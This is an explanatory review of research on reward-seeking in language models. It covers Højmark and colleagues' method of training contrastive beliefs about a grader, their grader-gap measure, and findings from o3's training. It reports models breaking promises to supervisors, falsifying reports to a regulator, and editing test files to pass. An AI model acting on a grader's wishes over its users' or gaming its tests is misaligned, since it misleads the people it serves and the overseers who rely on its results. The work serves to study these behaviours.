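Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be the simplest method, but a model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognised the contrast between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. The *Unsong* test, which adds a sentence about who will score the reply, could fail for the same reason.

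Højmark and colleagues instead used training to give models a belief about what a grader rewards. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world where OpenAI's code grader rewards a certain style, and then trained the model under study on them. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how an AI behaves, so the model had no example to copy.

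Early attempts with one belief at a time failed. The researchers trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an invented EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what a grader likes could adopt it for the user's sake, assuming that users like the same things.

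The solution was to give the grader and another authority opposite preferences. A Python programmer, for example, can build a list in one compact expression, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

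$f$ is the feature, here comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is the alternative. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other authority, and the subscripts show what each prefers. $R$ is the share of the copy's answers that have feature $f$. If one copy used comprehensions 90% of the time when the grader preferred them, and the other used them 20% of the time when users preferred them, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users' preference over the grader's. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored both preferences or given them equal weight.

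A share already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, so when Højmark and colleagues average over several features, they replace each $R$ with its log-odds, $\log \frac{R}{1-R}$. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is as large as a rise from 90% to 96%.

### Testing the measure

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models that they had trained to please a particular authority. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. The grader version, for example, favoured graders over users by 81 points. On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the user version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already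 leaned towards the grader.

A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded them for passing automated tests on coding tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had come to seek reward more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of doing so wouldn't explain the larger gaps.

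### The trend during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four stages of o3's skills training, again before any safety training. At each stage, they trained 36 copies of the model to cover every pair of authorities and three features of coding style, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew during training when the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU law, while the gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

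The growth was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less consistent on some others. Højmark and colleagues found that it was not adequately explained by later versions absorbing the documents better, or by their reasoning for longer and so having more chances to recall them. But the trend comes from a single training run of one model family.

They also tested whether the model would keep a promise, which matters more than coding style. In the documents for this test, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the other way round. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

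| Stage of o3's training | Taught that the grader rewards completion | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise at about the 87% rate in the table, so teaching it that the grader rewards completion changed little. Teaching it that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise almost every time. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises would not change with what the model believes about the grader. In a second test, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator, Højmark and colleagues again found that beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early version and a large difference to the late one.

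These results show that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behaviour, even against the wishes of the people it is supposed to serve. It is less clear why the model follows the grader. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones, so it is very unlikely to have chosen between the two preferences. In another transcript, about the promise, it recalled both preferences and followed the grader's. Højmark and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show which pattern is more common. Horton and Gerrig's memory account draws a similar distinction for human speakers.

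*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that reward-seeking and metagaming can occur separately, since a model can reason about a grader and then disregard it. It also mentions that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. That figure doesn't measure how often Opus followed the grader's wishes over anyone else's.

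### A model built to please reward models

The code grader in these documents scores programs, whereas a reward model trained on people's choices is closer to the raters behind a chatbot. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hold beliefs about what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model then acted on those beliefs. This shows that a model can use knowledge about its raters to behave in ways that suit them. It doesn't show that ordinary preference training produces such a model, because the researchers supplied the beliefs.

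Hoffend, in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, tested whether a related model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3, would favour reward models over other evaluators. The model had been trained on documents about reward models' biases, then to exploit those biases, and finally to resist questions about what it was doing. Each prompt stated that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature that was new to the model, such as bullet points or mentions of historical figures.

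Across the model's 2,250 replies, the stated feature appeared 80.0% of the time for both reward models and peer reviewers, and 78.4% of the time for general readers. Hoffend concluded that the model follows any stated preference equally, which would fit a learned pattern better than strategic reasoning about evaluators.

The test was too crude to support much of a conclusion. Hoffend's code counted a reply as using bullet points if it had more than three line breaks, and as mentioning a historical figure if it contained the digits "18" anywhere, so many ordinary replies would pass. The test also didn't include a version of the prompt without a stated preference, so nobody knows how much of the 80% was compliance.

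The replies to each evaluator came from only 15 different prompts, with 50 replies to each. If 12 of those prompts always passed and three always failed, whoever was judging, the score would be exactly 80.0%. The evaluators also never disagreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between them, unlike in measurements of the grader gap, where it must. Hoffend acknowledges that conflicting preferences would make a stronger test.

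### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

Researchers disagree about whether training on rewards mostly leaves models with reflexes or teaches them to pursue reward flexibly. A reflex is a learned habit that persists even when the model gets evidence that the habit no longer works. A model that pursues reward changes its behaviour when it learns that its grader rewards something else.

Those who emphasise reflexes point to the stock phrases and self-praise that many users dislike. When a user explains why a phrase is irritating, the model may agree, explain the problem well, and then use the phrase again. A model trying to please the user should stop, and so should one trying to please a judge of user satisfaction, because that judge would read the complaint too. But a grader with a simple rubric might only check whether a reply contains a certain kind of remark. The model could then have learned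 to include the remark everywhere, regardless of how any reader will react.

This suggests a simple check for the *Unsong* example, in which the user replies that they have read the novel twice and would rather not have it explained. The next time an obscure book came up, a model with a strong reflex would still write "for anyone not familiar", while a model that adapts to whoever is judging would drop the phrase unless it had reason to think the judge hadn't read the complaint.

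Researchers who emphasise the pursuit of reward cite the belief experiment, where changing only what the model had learned about its authorities changed whether it kept a promise. A reflex that ignored such beliefs couldn't produce that result. They also point out that models cheat fairly regularly on ordinary coding work, outside laboratory tests. Anthropic's steering experiment is less decisive because it removed the representation of the grader from the model's activations but did not vary the grader's preferences. It therefore can't distinguish a reflex triggered by detecting a grader from a deliberate attempt to please one.

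The two sides may be describing different situations. A coding task with a stated goal and automatic tests closely resembles a training exercise, and models may pursue reward there. An open-ended discussion of program design has no obvious score to maximise. Anthropic found little grader awareness in real coding sessions, which fits this view, and Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as varying with the setting.

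The evidence that models cheat because a task looks graded is still weak. Much of it is personal experience, and tasks that look graded are often also long and unsupervised. A person who checks every few minutes can correct a model before it starts to cheat. A fair comparison would give a model the same task with the same supervision, once with a visible score and once as an ordinary request.

The distinction between reflex and pursuit may also be less sharp than the terms suggest. A reflex can depend on subtle features of the situation. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, for example, a chatbot encouraged only the simulated users who would reward it. A model with enough reflexes of this kind could behave much as if it were following a plan.

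### From automated graders to human raters

Representing the grader is more useful to a coding model than to a chatbot trained on human preferences. Hidden tests check different things in each coding task, so a coding model can get more reward by estimating what the current tests check. A chatbot trained with a single reward model is scored according to the same preferences in every conversation. If that reward model favors explanations, always explaining will get the chatbot most of the available reward, and representing the grader will add little.

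Training also gives a model little information about individual human raters. A reward model combines the choices of many people, who often disagree, and the chatbot learns from that combination rather than from any one rater. If it did come to represent a rater, it would probably have a rough idea of what graders in general like, not a detailed picture of one person.

Rubrics that differ from prompt to prompt give a chatbot a reason to guess what the current rubric contains, much as a coding model guesses at hidden tests. Anthropic found most grader awareness in exercises graded by an exploitable language model, and the habits involved concerned presentation, which human raters also notice. These results are therefore probably more relevant to chatbots trained with rubrics than results about automatic tests are.

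Højmark and colleagues also expect the setting to matter, and suggest that a chatbot trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns reward when it is conversing, and a coding model when it is coding. Their experiments can't confirm this, because none of the tests was an ordinary conversation and the documents described an automated grader rather than human raters. The low rate of metagaming in ChatGPT doesn't rule out this possibility, since a model can take account of a rater without writing about one.

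The belief method could directly test whether a chatbot writes for its raters rather than its users. Researchers could train one copy of the chatbot on documents saying that its raters like having obscure references explained and its users don't, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They would then give both copies conversations in which the user has clearly read the book under discussion. If both copies explained references to the book equally often, the explanations would not depend on what the model believes about either group. If the first copy explained them more often, it would be serving its raters at the user's expense.
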